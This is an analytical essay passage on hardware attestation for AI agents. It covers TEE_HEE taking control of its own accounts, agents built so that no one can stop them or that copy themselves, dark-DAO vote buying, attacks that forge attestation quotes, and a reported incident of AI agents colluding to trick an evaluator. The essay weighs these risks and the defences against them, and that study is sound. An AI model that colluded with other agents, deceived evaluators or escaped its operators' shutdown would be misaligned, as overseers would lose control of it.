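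This prototype shows that the scripts can derive the right reference values, but it would not stop a script from cheating. By default it uses software imitations of a TPM and accepts whatever attestation key the other side sends. Each script also hashes its own file and writes the result to a register that it can reset, so a dishonest script could write the hash of an honest one instead. Imamura notes that in real use, a trusted part of the system, such as the Linux kernel's built-in measurement facility, would have to measure the scripts.

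The second prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Amazon's standard tools do not generally produce reproducible images, so Imamura used Nix. Two enclaves each reconstruct the other's build instructions, rebuild the other's image and compute its measurement. The measurements matched those recorded when Imamura built the original images. The prototype does not go on to exchange quotes.

Rebuilding took about 6.85 seconds, roughly a hundred times longer than the 0.07 seconds for a version that only hashed the source. That delay is tolerable before a long negotiation, but not before every small trade. The enclaves in this test did nothing except rebuild each other. A real agent would have more software to rebuild, and its enclave would need room for all the build tools.

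The developers could use what Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues call attestable builds. The build runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement that a given source produced a given measurement. A would still reconstruct B's source, but could then check the signed statement instead of rebuilding the image. An untrusted party can deliver the statement, because A would reject a false one. But A has to trust the maker of the TEE that ran the build. If the build ran on an AMD machine and the agents run on Nitro Enclaves, A has to trust AMD as well as Amazon.

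### Updates and first meetings

Since each program carries the instructions of all the others, changing one changes every measurement, and the developers have to rebuild and redeploy the whole group. Imamura proposes improving this so that a change affects only the programs that refer to the changed one, directly or through others. This would help in a large system where most checks run in one direction, but not with two agents that check each other, because each refers to the other.

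A bigger limitation for autonomous agents is that the developers must combine their programs before anyone runs them, as Chen and Zhang's method also requires. Both methods suit partners who know each other in advance, but not agents that meet for the first time. Such agents could avoid the circularity by sending each other their source code along with their quotes. A's code would contain a rule for judging programs in place of B's hash, so the check would depend on how well A can judge unfamiliar code.

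Two agents that have never met can also check each other through a registry. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for agents from different organisations. The registry issues each agent a signed identity card, which ties the agent's public key to its developer, its operator, a hash of its code and the environment it runs in. The card also limits what the agent may do. When two agents meet, their cards are checked against the registry, and each agent signs a random number to show that it holds the private key matching the public key on its card. They may then do only what both cards allow.

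Zou and colleagues call this exchange mutual attestation, but it establishes less than an exchange of quotes would. The registry checks the code hash when it issues the card, and the exchange does not measure the code again. An operator who later replaced the program could still pass if the new program could use the old key. The design assumes that the separate component guarding the key never signs without authorisation. It allows three ways to protect the key, of which a TEE is the strongest and a file with restricted access is the weakest.

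As described, the exchange has other weaknesses. Each agent signs a number it chose itself, so its signature does not tie the reply to the other agent's challenge. The agents also derive their shared secret by hashing values they sent each other, so an eavesdropper could derive it too unless the channel was already encrypted. Zou and colleagues present the protocol as a framework and leave formal proofs and performance tests to later work.

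InterSAGE is still more practical than Imamura's construction for agents that meet and change often. It does not require developers to share source code, and an update to one agent does not change anyone else's program. But it depends on the registry's honesty, much as AWS's scheme depends on its notary. Omega, which Forough and colleagues describe, still uses hardware evidence. Its agents' messages include an attested commitment to their full software configuration, including the model and tools they use. The recipient still needs a reference value to compare with the commitment.

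Even with all of B's source, A must judge what the program will do. If B's developer keeps the source private, A has only its hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests having a language model inside a TEE inspect the private code and issue a score tied to the code's hash. A could match that hash to B's quote without seeing the code, but would rely on the model to find any backdoor the developer tried to hide.

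## The case for agents independent of their operators

Reading and approving B's program does A little good if B's owner can log in to B's accounts and act in its place. Some developers therefore want agents to hold their own passwords and keys, with evidence that no person has a copy. They rely on key encumbrance, which means holding a secret key inside a TEE so that its owner cannot use it outside fixed rules. (People can also bind their own keys this way, which the next section discusses.)

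Truth Terminal, a chatbot that Andy Ayrey launched in June 2024, shows why proponents want agents independent of their operators. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) reports that it obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that a cryptocurrency its fans created reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. But people posted its answers to X by hand, and Ayrey also had access to the account, so followers could not tell which actions were the program's own. The AI company Nous Research calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside.

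### How TEE_HEE took over its accounts

On 29 October 2024, people from Nous Research and the blockchain research group Flashbots launched TEE_HEE, an agent meant to solve this problem. It had an X account, a Cock.li email account and an Ethereum wallet. It ran in a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX, with no remote login through which an administrator could change it.

The wallet was the easy part, because the program could generate the private key inside the TEE and never send it out. The X account was harder, since people had set it up and knew its password. Nous Research describes how the program took it over:

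1. The developers gave the program the mailbox's address and password. The program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options, then replaced the password with one it had generated inside the TEE.
2. Using a browser inside the TEE, it logged in to X and replaced that password too.
3. It made the mailbox the account's email address and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions, since a developer could have used any of these to get back in.
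4. It obtained an access token from X, which let it post without the browser. It then posted every 30 minutes.

Immediately after resetting the password, the program requested a quote with the account's name in the free field. This links the quote to the account, as long as the source code lets the program request such a quote only after it has taken control of the account.

The developers also set a time limit. On 5 November 2024, seven days after launch, the program was to print the account's credentials to a log so that the developers could recover the account or pass it to another agent. Nous Research published its description at launch, so it doesn't cover whether this happened. The attestation quote has no expiry date. Someone who checked it on 10 November could have found it valid even if people had the password again, and would have learned of the time limit only from the source code.

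### How outsiders could check the quote

Phala, which developed the software that ran the virtual machine, explains how to check TEE_HEE's quote in *TEE Meme Coin Community*. Three registers in the quote cover the kernel and the first file system it loads. An outsider can download the published image, launch it with the same settings and compare the values. A fourth register is a running log, which the machine updates by hashing each new entry together with the old value, much as AMD's chip does with memory pages. TEE_HEE's log had three entries: a hash of the rest of the base image, a hash of the configuration file that names the program, and a hash of a certificate. Anyone who hashes these entries in order, starting from a value of zero, gets the value in the quote.

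The configuration file identified the program by the hash of its packaged image, which anyone could download. But the file also contained passwords for outside services, so the team could not publish it. Phala solved this with a zero-knowledge proof that a file with the measured hash names the public image in the right place. The proof hides the rest of the file, including any start-up arguments, which can change what a program does.

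Nous Research wrote that anyone could reproduce the measurement from the public code, but Phala acknowledged that the base image was not yet fully reproducible. Outsiders could confirm that the machine had loaded the published images, but to rule out a hidden addition they had to inspect those images rather than rely on the source code.

### What remained in other people's hands

The language model ran outside the TEE. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to AI models, and Nous Research says the design relied on trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully. The TEE protected the agent's memory, its accounts and the loop that controlled when to call the model, but the quote did not show which model had written a post, or even that a model had written it.

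If the hardware and the published code were sound, the quote was good evidence that the developers did not have the new password or the wallet's key before the time limit, and that nobody edited the program while it ran. Several parties could still interfere:

| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| The machine's operator | Switch the machine off, cut its connection, or delay messages |
| X | Suspend the account or reset its password |
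| Cock.li | Open the mailbox and use it to request a new X password |
| OpenRouter or the model's host | Refuse a query or return a different answer |
| The program's authors | Write instructions into the code before launch |

The power of the people who wrote the agent's code is the easiest to overlook. They could have included a line that sends the wallet's balance to their own address after a month, and the attestation quote would have been just as valid. The seven-day release was a harmless instruction of this kind, which let people get the account back without anyone having to touch the agent.

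*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* distinguishes "intelligence autonomy", the ability to decide what to do, from "execution autonomy", the ability to keep running without anyone's permission. A wallet gives an agent neither kind. TEE_HEE's attestation quote showed a limited form of execution autonomy, since the developers could not act through its account but could still shut down its only machine, as Nous Research says.

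### Later systems

Some later projects made larger claims. Spore.fun is a platform on which agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and create new agents if the tokens do well. Its agents run in TEEs on Phala's network, and Phala advertises "verifiable autonomy" and evolution without human intervention. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studies the platform as an experiment in artificial evolution. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) states that even the original developers cannot terminate an agent once it is running.

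But a developer told Hu and colleagues in a 2025 interview, "We added a kill-switch to SPORE.FUN." If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running the agent. The two accounts are compatible if only this automatic rule can stop an agent. Whoever runs a host machine can still switch that machine off, so the stronger claim also requires that another machine can restart the agent with the same keys.

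That requirement creates a problem for any agent whose keys exist only inside a TEE. Keys that never leave one machine are lost when it fails, but if they can move, someone has to decide which machines and which versions of the program may receive them. The same developer told Hu and colleagues that his company's key management system leaves this decision to a single key holder, a group of signers, or a vote on a blockchain. Whoever controls the decision has power over the agent, even if the TEE guards the keys well.

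*TEE.CEO*, a project on Flashbots' forum, runs the language model inside trusted hardware. According to its description, the model for private conversations runs in the TEE of an NVIDIA H200 GPU, while TDX handles public operations such as posting. Users would then not need to trust a service like OpenRouter, provided they check the attestation quotes for both parts.

In February 2026 the company EigenCloud held a contest for agents that run in its TEE service. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* describes its favourites. The winner, Molt Negotiation, keeps each agent's bargaining strategy private, signs every move and settles through an escrow on a blockchain. Another favourite, Alfred, is a personal assistant that hashes its behaviour settings at start-up and attaches the hash to every reply. EigenCloud presents this as a way for other agents to check Alfred before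 dealing with it. But any program could copy the hash into its replies, so a counterpart would also need a signature on each reply and an attestation quote for the program that signs it.

EigenCloud gives no quote or reference value for any of the five, so its article is evidence only of what the developers set out to build. It calls one of them, a platform for whistleblowers, "still just a demo". In the title, EigenCloud also promises honesty, which a quote cannot establish. *Evidence bundle*, a public page for an app in a TEE, makes a more careful claim. It automatically checks that the running code matches the public repository, but leaves readers to judge whether that code does what it should.

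Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tried to establish an agent's identity without a TEE. Suzuki's agent is a neural network of 416 numbers, all computed from its private key. The agent records a hash of these numbers on a test version of the Solana blockchain, and each later step needs a cryptographic proof that it used the same numbers. The agent ran for 2.36 days without a rejected step, and the blockchain rejected a substituted network. But the operator still holds the machine that stores the key, and Suzuki says the operator can halt or seize the agent. The method can show that the same network is still acting, but it can't rule out that a person has its key.

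*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) classifies AI agents on blockchains and finds almost none that manage their own funds, take part in governance and offer cryptographic evidence of their reasoning.

### Why a counterpart might want an independent agent

An independent agent meets two conditions for a binding promise: only the TEE holds the key to its money, and its owner cannot change its program. If such an agent agrees to pay A for the dataset next week, its owner cannot overrule it before then. One developer told Hu and colleagues that people trust such agents in crypto markets because no human has the keys needed to suddenly sell off the agent's holdings.

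Owners usually want the opposite arrangement. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes services such as Turnkey, where a TEE holds the keys and signs payments for an agent that never sees the keys. The TEE checks each payment against spending limits and a list of permitted recipients, which the owner can update quickly. This protects the owner from a faulty or hijacked agent, but it doesn't protect A, because the owner could take A off the list before the payment is due.

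A needs B to be independent only until the deal is complete. The seven days in TEE_HEE's design would be enough for a sale that settles the same afternoon, but not for a loan repaid over a year. Independence also has a drawback for A. If a bug makes B's program pay the wrong amount, B's owner cannot correct the payment, even if the owner agrees that A is right.

### Faulty agents and unclear responsibility

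The main objection centres on this drawback. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked with agents of this kind and analysed ten recorded talks. They found that the infrastructure meant to remove the need to trust people also keeps people from correcting the mistakes of the language models it protects. They list these agents as having no kill switch by default. Most interviewees were developers they found through personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of which problems builders have met than of how common those problems are.

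People can manipulate a sealed agent without breaking into it. On Spore.fun, people sent an agent so many posts about a token that it came to treat the token as its own. The attack changed only the agent's memory, which the measurement does not cover, so an attestation quote would have looked the same before and after. An ordinary operator could have deleted the false memory, but with a sealed agent this is possible only if someone provided for it in advance.

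An agent that can copy itself would be harder to stop than one on a single machine. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe agents that earn enough to pay for their own computing and start copies with other providers. Such a line of agents could survive when

rate of new copies > rate of shutdowns.

This does not require a TEE, and a TEE makes copying harder if the keys cannot move. But it would stop a host from seeing what a copy was doing. *on the loose* points out that an agent without an owner is not necessarily rogue. If it did become harmful, there would be no single point from which to shut it down.

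It is also unclear who would answer for the harm. Hu and Rong argue that the operators of each layer beneath an agent, from the cables to the TEE, have good reason to deny responsibility for what runs above them. The host of a TEE, for example, cannot see the program's data. The agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. One developer in the interviews thought that his team remained legally responsible because it could still keep the agent running or stop it. If that is the test, developers could escape responsibility by giving up control, which would reward them for building agents that nobody can stop.

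To prevent this, Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could treat an agent as a legal entity for limited purposes, so that a court could fine it or seize its funds, while those who enable or profit from it stay liable. They warn that full legal personhood could shield the people behind the agent. Their proposal to freeze the agent's money conflicts with the purpose of a sealed wallet, though, because a court cannot order a transfer that no person can make.

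Defenders of independent agents reply that people can keep some control if the rules are public and part of the attested code. Developers in the interviews suggested human "counsellors" who can veto risky actions, and groups of signers who must approve upgrades or can freeze the agent. Others noted that most current agents stop working once someone cuts off their data or model access.

Hu and colleagues object that a kill switch defeats the purpose, since it leaves people in control. Whether it does so for a counterpart depends on what the switch can do. A switch that only stops the agent adds little to the operator's existing power to turn off the machine, and an escrow can protect a deal against either kind of shutdown. A switch that lets someone redirect the agent's money, or replace its program at once, would undo the commitment. An upgrade rule with a published waiting period weakens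 the commitment less, because A can refuse any deal that would not settle before a new version takes effect.

Stopping an agent does not recover its money. If the only key to a wallet is in a TEE that never runs again, the funds are lost. A timed release like TEE_HEE's avoids this if it covers the wallet as well as the account. Qu and colleagues also suggest requiring an agent to post a bond. If someone outside the TEE holds the bond from the start, a court can use it to compensate victims without the agent's key.

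## The case that trusted hardware makes collusion easier

The commitments that would let A and B complete an honest sale would also let two rivals fix a price. Suppose that A and B sell similar datasets. If both keep the price high, both earn more at their customers' expense, but either can earn more still by secretly undercutting the other. Neither can sue the other for undercutting, because no court enforces a price-fixing agreement. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the temptation to defect protects the customers. Sun and colleagues, who favour commitment devices, list collusive pricing in online shops and at petrol stations among the harms algorithms can cause.

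Vote buying usually fails for similar reasons. In *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (Hacking Distributed, 2018), Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels point out that buying votes is a crime in most elections, that a secret ballot lets voters take the money and vote as they like, and that the buyer may never pay. On a blockchain, voters and buyers can hide behind pseudonyms, and attested code lets each side make sure the other keeps the deal.

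### Renting out a key

This relies on key encumbrance, which the previous section described as a way to protect an agent's keys from its operator. Most systems assume that a valid signature means one person knows the secret key and can sign anything with it. Kelkar, Babel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Complete Knowledge* that this assumption no longer holds, because the program that guards an encumbered key can sign for several people, each under different rules, without any of them knowing the key.

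Suppose Alice's blockchain address has passed an identity check that Mallory would fail because he is on a sanctions list. A program inside a TEE can hold Alice's key and let Mallory spend 99 per cent of any money that arrives from a particular sender, leaving 1 per cent to Alice as rent. Neither can take the other's share. The key must have been inside the TEE from the start, because otherwise Alice might have kept a copy, which would let her take everything.

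Outsiders see only an ordinary address, because a signature has the same form whether a TEE or a laptop produced it, and the blockchain records nothing else. Alice can show Mallory an attestation quote in private and has no reason to show it to anyone else.

Encumbrance can also harm people who take no part in it. Messaging apps such as Signal let Alice forge messages from Bob, so she cannot prove to an outsider what he really wrote. Kelkar and colleagues describe an attack, which they credit to Gunn and others, in which Alice keeps her key in a TEE that prevents her from forging messages. Her record of the conversation then becomes evidence against Bob, who cannot detect the attack.

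### How a dark DAO buys votes

A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) is a group that holds money on a blockchain and votes on how to use it. Members usually have one vote for each token they own. A dark DAO is a cartel that secretly buys such votes. In the 2018 design, both sides run programs in SGX enclaves:

1. The voter installs a wallet program that the buyer has specified. It runs in an enclave and holds the key to the voter's tokens.
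2. The wallet sends the buyer's enclave a quote and proof of its balance. The voter, in turn, checks a quote for the program that will make the payments.
3. The buyer's enclave adds the address and balance to a private list. The voter can go on using the wallet as usual, and can even move the tokens out, but then gets no payment.
4. When the moment comes, the wallet signs the vote that the buyer wants and sends a receipt.
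5. After the vote, the buyer's enclave strikes off anyone who has moved their tokens or changed their vote. It publishes a single hash that commits to the list of people to be paid, and gives each of them a short proof that they are on it. They use this proof to claim their money.

The voter cannot take the money and vote the other way, because the only program with the key will not sign such a vote. The attested program makes the payments, so the buyer cannot withhold the money after getting the vote. The wallet program also has no instruction that lets the buyer spend the voter's tokens, which the voter can check in the source code.

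Either side could still switch off its machine. Daian and his co-authors would therefore spread the buyer's program over a network of enclaves, backed by a blockchain contract that gives the buyer a financial reason to keep them running. On the voter's side, Kelkar and colleagues note that a single TEE guarantees only that the vote is either cast the buyer's way or not cast at all. This still helps a buyer who expects the voter to be an opponent.

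The scheme can stay secret because the list exists only inside the buyer's enclaves. The program can hide the total even from the buyer. It can also collect pledges until they reach a secret threshold and do nothing if they fall short, so a failed attempt leaves no trace. Hacking Distributed adds that someone who expects to lose a vote could run a dark DAO for the winning side just to discredit the result. However, payment claims on a public blockchain could later reveal who sold their votes.

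In 2018 the authors also noted that running the design on SGX required a licence from Intel, which was unlikely to grant one for malicious software. They expected other hardware to remove this obstacle. Flaws in the TEE or a backdoor in the wallet could also weaken the scheme.

### A bribe, a threshold and a vote

In a hypothetical DAO, holders usually vote only 2 million of the 10 million tokens. A company asks for $1 million from the treasury and expects to lose by 1.2 million votes to 800,000. It needs just over 400,000 more votes, and people who never vote are the obvious sellers. It offers 5 cents a token and sets a threshold of 500,000 tokens, so the bribe costs $25,000.

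A member with 1,000 tokens would get $50 for selling their vote. If the proposal passes, the treasury loses 10 cents for every token, which costs this member $100. If 500 such members sell, each ends up $50 worse off than if nobody had. But selling makes sense for each of them unless they think their own vote has at least an even chance of deciding the result, and the real chance is far smaller. Attestation lets each seller make a deal with the buyer, but it doesn't help the sellers refuse together.

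If members pledge only 300,000 tokens, the company would lose by 1.2 million to 1.1 million, so the program casts no votes and pays nothing, and nobody outside finds out. If they pledge 500,000, the company wins by 1.3 million to 1.2 million. Without attestation, the company would have to guess how many sellers would keep their word. If only half did, the 500,000 pledges would yield 250,000 votes and the company would lose.

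A credible promise can make the bribe much cheaper. Suppose the company instead offers each of the 500 members $1, plus another $100 if that member's vote turns out to be decisive. Selling now leaves a member $1 better off whatever the others do. If all 500 accept, the company wins by 100,000 votes, so no member is decisive and the company pays only $500. Members would accept only if they were sure of getting the extra $100 in a close vote. An attested program that holds the full $50,500 can assure them of that.

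### Working prototypes

By 2023 there were two working prototypes of a dark DAO. Both ran on Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs its contracts inside TEEs, so a programmer needed no special knowledge of the hardware. The first targeted Snapshot, a website where DAOs vote by signed message. Snapshot then had more than 28,000 voting spaces.

Snapshot lets people change their vote until the poll closes, so a buyer must also stop the seller from voting again. The prototype's wallet does this separately for each proposal. Once the owner has sold a vote, only the dark DAO can sign ballots on that proposal, but the owner can still use the key for everything else. Signing a ballot in advance doesn't help the owner cheat, because each ballot contains a hash of the proposal's exact text and creation time, which are hard to predict.

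At October 2023 prices, a voter paid about a third of a cent in fees to open a wallet, join the scheme and collect one bribe. Installing the buyer's contracts cost about two cents, so the bribe itself was effectively the only expense.

The second prototype let people sell votes simply by holding a token. Traders deposit a DAO's tokens in encumbered accounts and receive substitute tokens, which anyone can buy on an ordinary exchange. The program auctions off the votes, and holders of the substitutes have a claim on the original tokens and a share of the bribes. Depositing tokens cost about $4 in fees on the Ethereum blockchain, and withdrawing them cost slightly less. This version hides less because each withdrawal reveals an account in the scheme, so an investigator could find more accounts by repeatedly depositing and withdrawing tokens.

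An investigator can also pose as a buyer in the first prototype and learn the addresses of people who sell. But the investigator has to pay real bribes, and the sellers can move their tokens to new addresses afterwards. Sapphire is a cheaper source of clues because it publishes the sender and recipient of every transaction.

Identity checks do not solve the problem. Some DAOs limit the power of the rich with quadratic voting, in which a member's voting weight is the square root of their holding. A member with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. If they keep 4 tokens and lend 4 to each of 63 real people with encumbered keys, the 64 accounts have a combined weight of 64 × 2 = 128. The lender controls eight times as much voting power, and the program guarantees that the tokens come back.

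In *Liquefaction*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) extended the idea from votes to almost anything a key controls. They built a general wallet platform, also on Sapphire, in which users attach rules to a key and share it with others. A dark DAO is one possible set of rules. They also tried the platform on a Flashbots soulbound token, a credential that its holder cannot transfer. Encumbrance gets around this restriction by letting someone else use the credential while it stays at the same address. They mainly challenge the assumption that each private key, and whatever it controls, belongs to one person or organisation.

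### Proving complete knowledge of a key

As a defence, Kelkar and colleagues propose requiring voters to prove "complete knowledge" of their keys. An ordinary proof of knowledge shows only that someone can compute with a key, and a TEE can produce one on its owner's behalf. A proof of complete knowledge also shows that the owner could have read the whole key while making the proof. Because the owner might have kept a copy outside the TEE, a single proof is enough to prevent buyers from relying on the TEE's restrictions.

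The first version of the proof uses one TEE to show that a key isn't locked inside another. The owner puts the key into a small program that reveals it on request, and an attestation quote shows that this program was running. Kelkar and colleagues built a phone app that does this. The method assumes that nobody can practically run one TEE inside another, because doing so would keep the revealed key hidden from its owner.

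The second version uses the chips that Bitcoin miners use to compute hashes quickly. They accept only unencrypted input, so the owner can see everything that goes into them. In a common type of proof, the prover chooses a random number r, receives a challenge c, and answers with

z = r + c × key.

One answer reveals nothing about the key, because r is unknown. Two answers with the same r reveal it. If r is 4 and the key is 7, the challenge 2 gives 18 and the challenge 5 gives 39. The answers differ by 21 and the challenges by 3, and 21/3 is the key. (Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders modulo a very large prime.)

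The proof uses this weakness as a safeguard. The prover must keep trying challenges with the same r until the hash of an answer meets a rare condition, such as beginning with many zeros. Only the mining chip can make the huge number of attempts this takes before the deadline, and a TEE that did all the hashing itself would be too slow. The chip's input therefore contains many answers with the same r, so anyone watching the cable can work out the key.

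This is a heavy burden for honest voters, few of whom own mining hardware. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) reduces it by making the prover compute the hashes one after another. This requires far fewer hashes, so voters might be able to use ordinary computers. It works especially well against groups who split a key among several machines, because those machines must exchange messages at every step. A variant that needs a lot of memory throughout protects better against TEEs.

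The defence has other gaps. Someone who has broken the TEE used for the first version can forge the quote and claim complete knowledge of a key they cannot read. The proof also shows only that voters can vote against the buyer, not that they will. If votes are public and final, a buyer can pay after seeing the right vote, without encumbering anyone's key. Kelkar and colleagues therefore describe complete knowledge as necessary for preventing coercion in these systems, not as sufficient. Complete knowledge also does not fully repair schemes in which an authority issues secret voting keys and voters protect themselves by showing a buyer fake ones, because the buyer can still use a TEE to learn which key is real.

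### What AI agents know about each other

AI agents that are meant to check each other could use the same means to cover for each other. Duclaux and colleagues studied whether collusion becomes more likely as programs learn more about one another. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation represents collusion. Each player scores 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Players choose from eight programs. Some always make the same move, some simulate the opponent, and some, like the DUPOC program described earlier, search for proofs about it.

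In these experiments, a program receives the probability that its opponent is each of the eight programs, without necessarily seeing the opponent's code. It cooperates if the probability that its opponent is one it would cooperate with is at least α, its level of caution. Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent that these probabilities remove, from 0 to 1. Duclaux and colleagues tested 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They based the probabilities either on how similarly the programs behave or on how similar their code looks. For each combination they calculated the equilibria, and simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common.

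Full cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. With information about behaviour and α at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the threshold was only 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. With α at 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges where they kept cycling.

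Even with full transparency, mutual defection remained an equilibrium, but no simulated population settled there. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players chose DUPOC at least one time in nine. The exact results depend on the choice of programs, and some depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If the assumed answer is wrong, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but there is no single threshold above which it occurs.

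Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each player can always switch to a program that moves differently but looks the same to the opponent, the stable outcomes in which players do not randomise are the same as in the ordinary game. Programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma then cannot sustain cooperation. Testing a program from outside can leave room for such a switch, because the program may behave differently once the test is over, but a genuine attestation quote for known source code leaves much less room.

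These are tiny programs, and Duclaux and colleagues expect, but have not shown, that language models behave the same way. Models may also collude without such evidence. The paper cites reports of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. It does not mention attestation in connection with the incident. If copies of one model already cooperate this readily, attestation probably matters more for agents from different developers, which have less reason to trust each other.

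### Whether the benefits are worth the risk

Defenders of encumbrance say it has honest uses, such as protecting agents' keys and helping groups that have a legitimate need for secrecy. ConstitutionDAO raised money in public to bid at an auction and lost, apparently in part because rivals could see how much it had. Its members could have kept their contributions in encumbered wallets, which would have committed the money to the bid while hiding it from other bidders. Austgen and colleagues list constructive uses like these alongside the harmful ones.

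Critics reply that the benefits go to people who choose encumbrance, while much of the harm falls on others, such as a cartel's customers or the other members of a DAO. Honest traders can also use courts and reputations, which are of little use to a secret cartel, so attestation may help cartels more than it helps honest traders. But a cartel has no other remedy if a member cheats with a forged attestation quote, so it needs more confidence in the hardware than honest traders do.

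People also buy votes without TEEs. Daian and his co-authors published a working contract that takes cryptocurrency deposits, votes with them, and returns them with a bribe. Not everyone thinks vote buying is harmful. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* covers platforms that sell votes openly, including LobbyFi and Event Horizon, and discusses altruistic vote buying as well as manipulation. It offers DAOs a choice of strategies. But other members can see an open sale and respond before the vote closes, which they can't do when a dark DAO buys the votes.

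Chip makers are poorly placed to prevent the harmful uses. Intel could refuse a licence to a program openly identified as a dark DAO, but on Sapphire the vote buyer's code is just another contract. The people who design votes and oversight have more options. Hacking Distributed recommends treating votes on a blockchain as signals of opinion, not as binding decisions. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers of AI oversight should control how much the agents can learn about each other.

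Requiring complete knowledge would also exclude honest agents that keep their keys from their operators. TEE_HEE, for example, could have passed the test only by making its wallet key available to the people it was built to keep out.

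## Forged quotes from software attacks

Every use of attestation described so far, honest or collusive, assumes that B's operator cannot get a valid quote for a program that B is not running. Researchers have broken that assumption several times with software alone, on both Intel's and AMD's chips. In the dataset sale, an operator could cheat A in three ways:

- **Steal the attestation key.** The operator can then sign any measurement, on any computer, with no TEE at all.
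- **Make a genuine chip sign a false measurement.** The key stays in the chip, so the operator can do this only on a machine they control.
- **Read the secrets of the right program.** The quote is true, but the private key that B's program created for the sale is in its memory. With that key, the operator can decrypt A's sample and sign messages as if they were the program.

Most of these attacks require control of the hypervisor, and some also require control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine. TEEs are supposed to withstand an attacker who has this control. B's owner has it if B runs on a server the owner bought. If B runs in a cloud, the owner would need the provider's help or have to break into the host.

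### Attestation keys stolen from Intel's SGX

To save time, a processor starts work on instructions before it knows whether they are allowed, and discards the results if they are not. The discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program can detect these traces by timing its own memory accesses. Foreshadow, a 2018 attack, used this effect to read enclave data in the cache, and its discoverers extracted an attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave. Intel fixed the flaw, but in 2020 the SGAxe attack reached attestation keys again. It captured data on its way out of the cache, including the key that protected the quoting enclave's stored secrets, which included the attestation key.

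In *SoK: SGX.Fail*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues describe an emulator they wrote that runs SGX enclaves outside SGX, on almost any processor, and signs their quotes with a stolen key. Whoever runs the emulator can read and change everything in the enclave, while a remote party receives a quote that passes verification as if it came from an Intel chip. The signature scheme that SGX used at the time could hide which chip had signed a quote, so nobody could trace a forged quote to the chip whose key was stolen.

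Intel patches such flaws, and its attestation service then reports unpatched machines as out of date. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked six serious flaws across six motherboard makers and found that the makers had posted updates for half their products about 52 days after a flaw became public. Owners then had to install the update, often by hand.

Intel also waited before it stopped trusting unpatched machines. For two flaws published around August 2022, it first planned to do so by March 2023. It then brought the date forward to 29 November 2022, but some popular servers and desktops had until January 2023.

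In the meantime, van Schaik and colleagues used a vulnerable server to join Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX to keep its users' data private. The network gave the server's enclave a copy of the secret seed that protects that data. The researchers extracted the seed, which was enough to decrypt the state of every contract on the network. Secret Network then stopped admitting machines with that flaw, but its design made the seed hard to replace, and no patch could make past transactions private again.

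Some software accepts machines that Intel has marked as out of date. PowerDVD, which plays Blu-ray discs on PCs, did so because its maker could not expect every customer to update their BIOS.

### AMD's chip keys

The first versions of SEV gave each chip one permanent attestation key. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2019), Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that an attacker could reinstall old firmware with a known flaw, run their own code on the chip's security processor (the small processor that measures virtual machines and signs quotes) and take the key. The firmware version was only a field in the quote, so the attacker could then sign quotes listing any version. Updating the firmware did not help, because the chip kept the same key.

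SEV-SNP solves this with its separate key for each firmware version. The chip derives a seed s(v) for each version v by repeatedly hashing a secret root seed in its fuses. In simplified form,

s(255) = root seed

s(v) = H( s(v+1) ) for every lower version v.

Suppose version 20 has a flaw and an attacker steals s(20). They can hash it to compute s(19), s(18) and so on, but they cannot reverse the hash to get s(21). If version 21 fixes the flaw, A can reject all quotes from earlier versions, which makes the stolen seed useless against A. In practice, AMD keeps separate version numbers for several layers of firmware and for the microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor carries out instructions.

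A flaw in the microcode became public in February 2025. According to AMD, researchers at Google found that the chip did not properly check signatures on microcode updates, so an administrator of the host could load malicious microcode and defeat SEV's protection. The flaw affected server chips from the EPYC 7001 series to the 9005 series, though AMD did not list the 9005 series until April. AMD had released most of the server fixes in December 2024. A virtual machine can confirm from its quote that the host has the fix, so A can refuse to deal with hosts without it.

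The version numbers are useful only while the root seed stays secret. In 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the seed from AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) chips, the first with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware, but not physical access.

They first had to run their own code on the security processor. AMD's signature on early Milan firmware covered the encrypted file but not the decrypted code, so they could make the chip run code that AMD had never signed by tampering with the decryption key. This gave them a seed only for the oldest firmware version. They then found that the chip stops software from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. A write that changes the seed also changes the keys derived from it, so an attacker can work out the whole seed by observing which writes change the keys.

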